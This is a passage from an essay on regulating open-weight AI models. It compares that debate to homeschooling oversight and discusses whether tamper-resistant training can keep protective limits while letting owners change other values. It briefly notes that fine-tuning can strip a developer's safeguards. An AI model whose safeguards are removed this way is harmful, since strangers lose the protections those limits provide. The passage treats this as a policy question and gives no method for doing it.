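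Opponents can reply, as Glanzer did about homeschooling, that officials should have evidence before they act. The law professor Nita Farahany reports a similar argument about AI in her newsletter. People who worry about bias want open weights so that researchers can examine them, people who worry about catastrophe want closed ones, and neither side has the evidence, so governments should collect it before they restrict anything. Reich answered Glanzer that nobody could get the evidence without registering and testing the children. That answer has less force for AI models, because a researcher can download an open-weight model, fine-tune it as a private owner might, and measure the result without entering anyone's home. The researcher still would not know how many owners fine-tune their models this way, or for what purpose.

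Fine-tuning may also remove a developer's safeguards. The kind of training that Aydin and colleagues propose could help by making the developer's values harder to remove, but it could also stop a Toronto mother from replacing the developer's idea of humility with her own. Developers would need to make the few limits that protect strangers hard to remove while leaving the other values open to change, and Aydin and colleagues do not show that training can do this.
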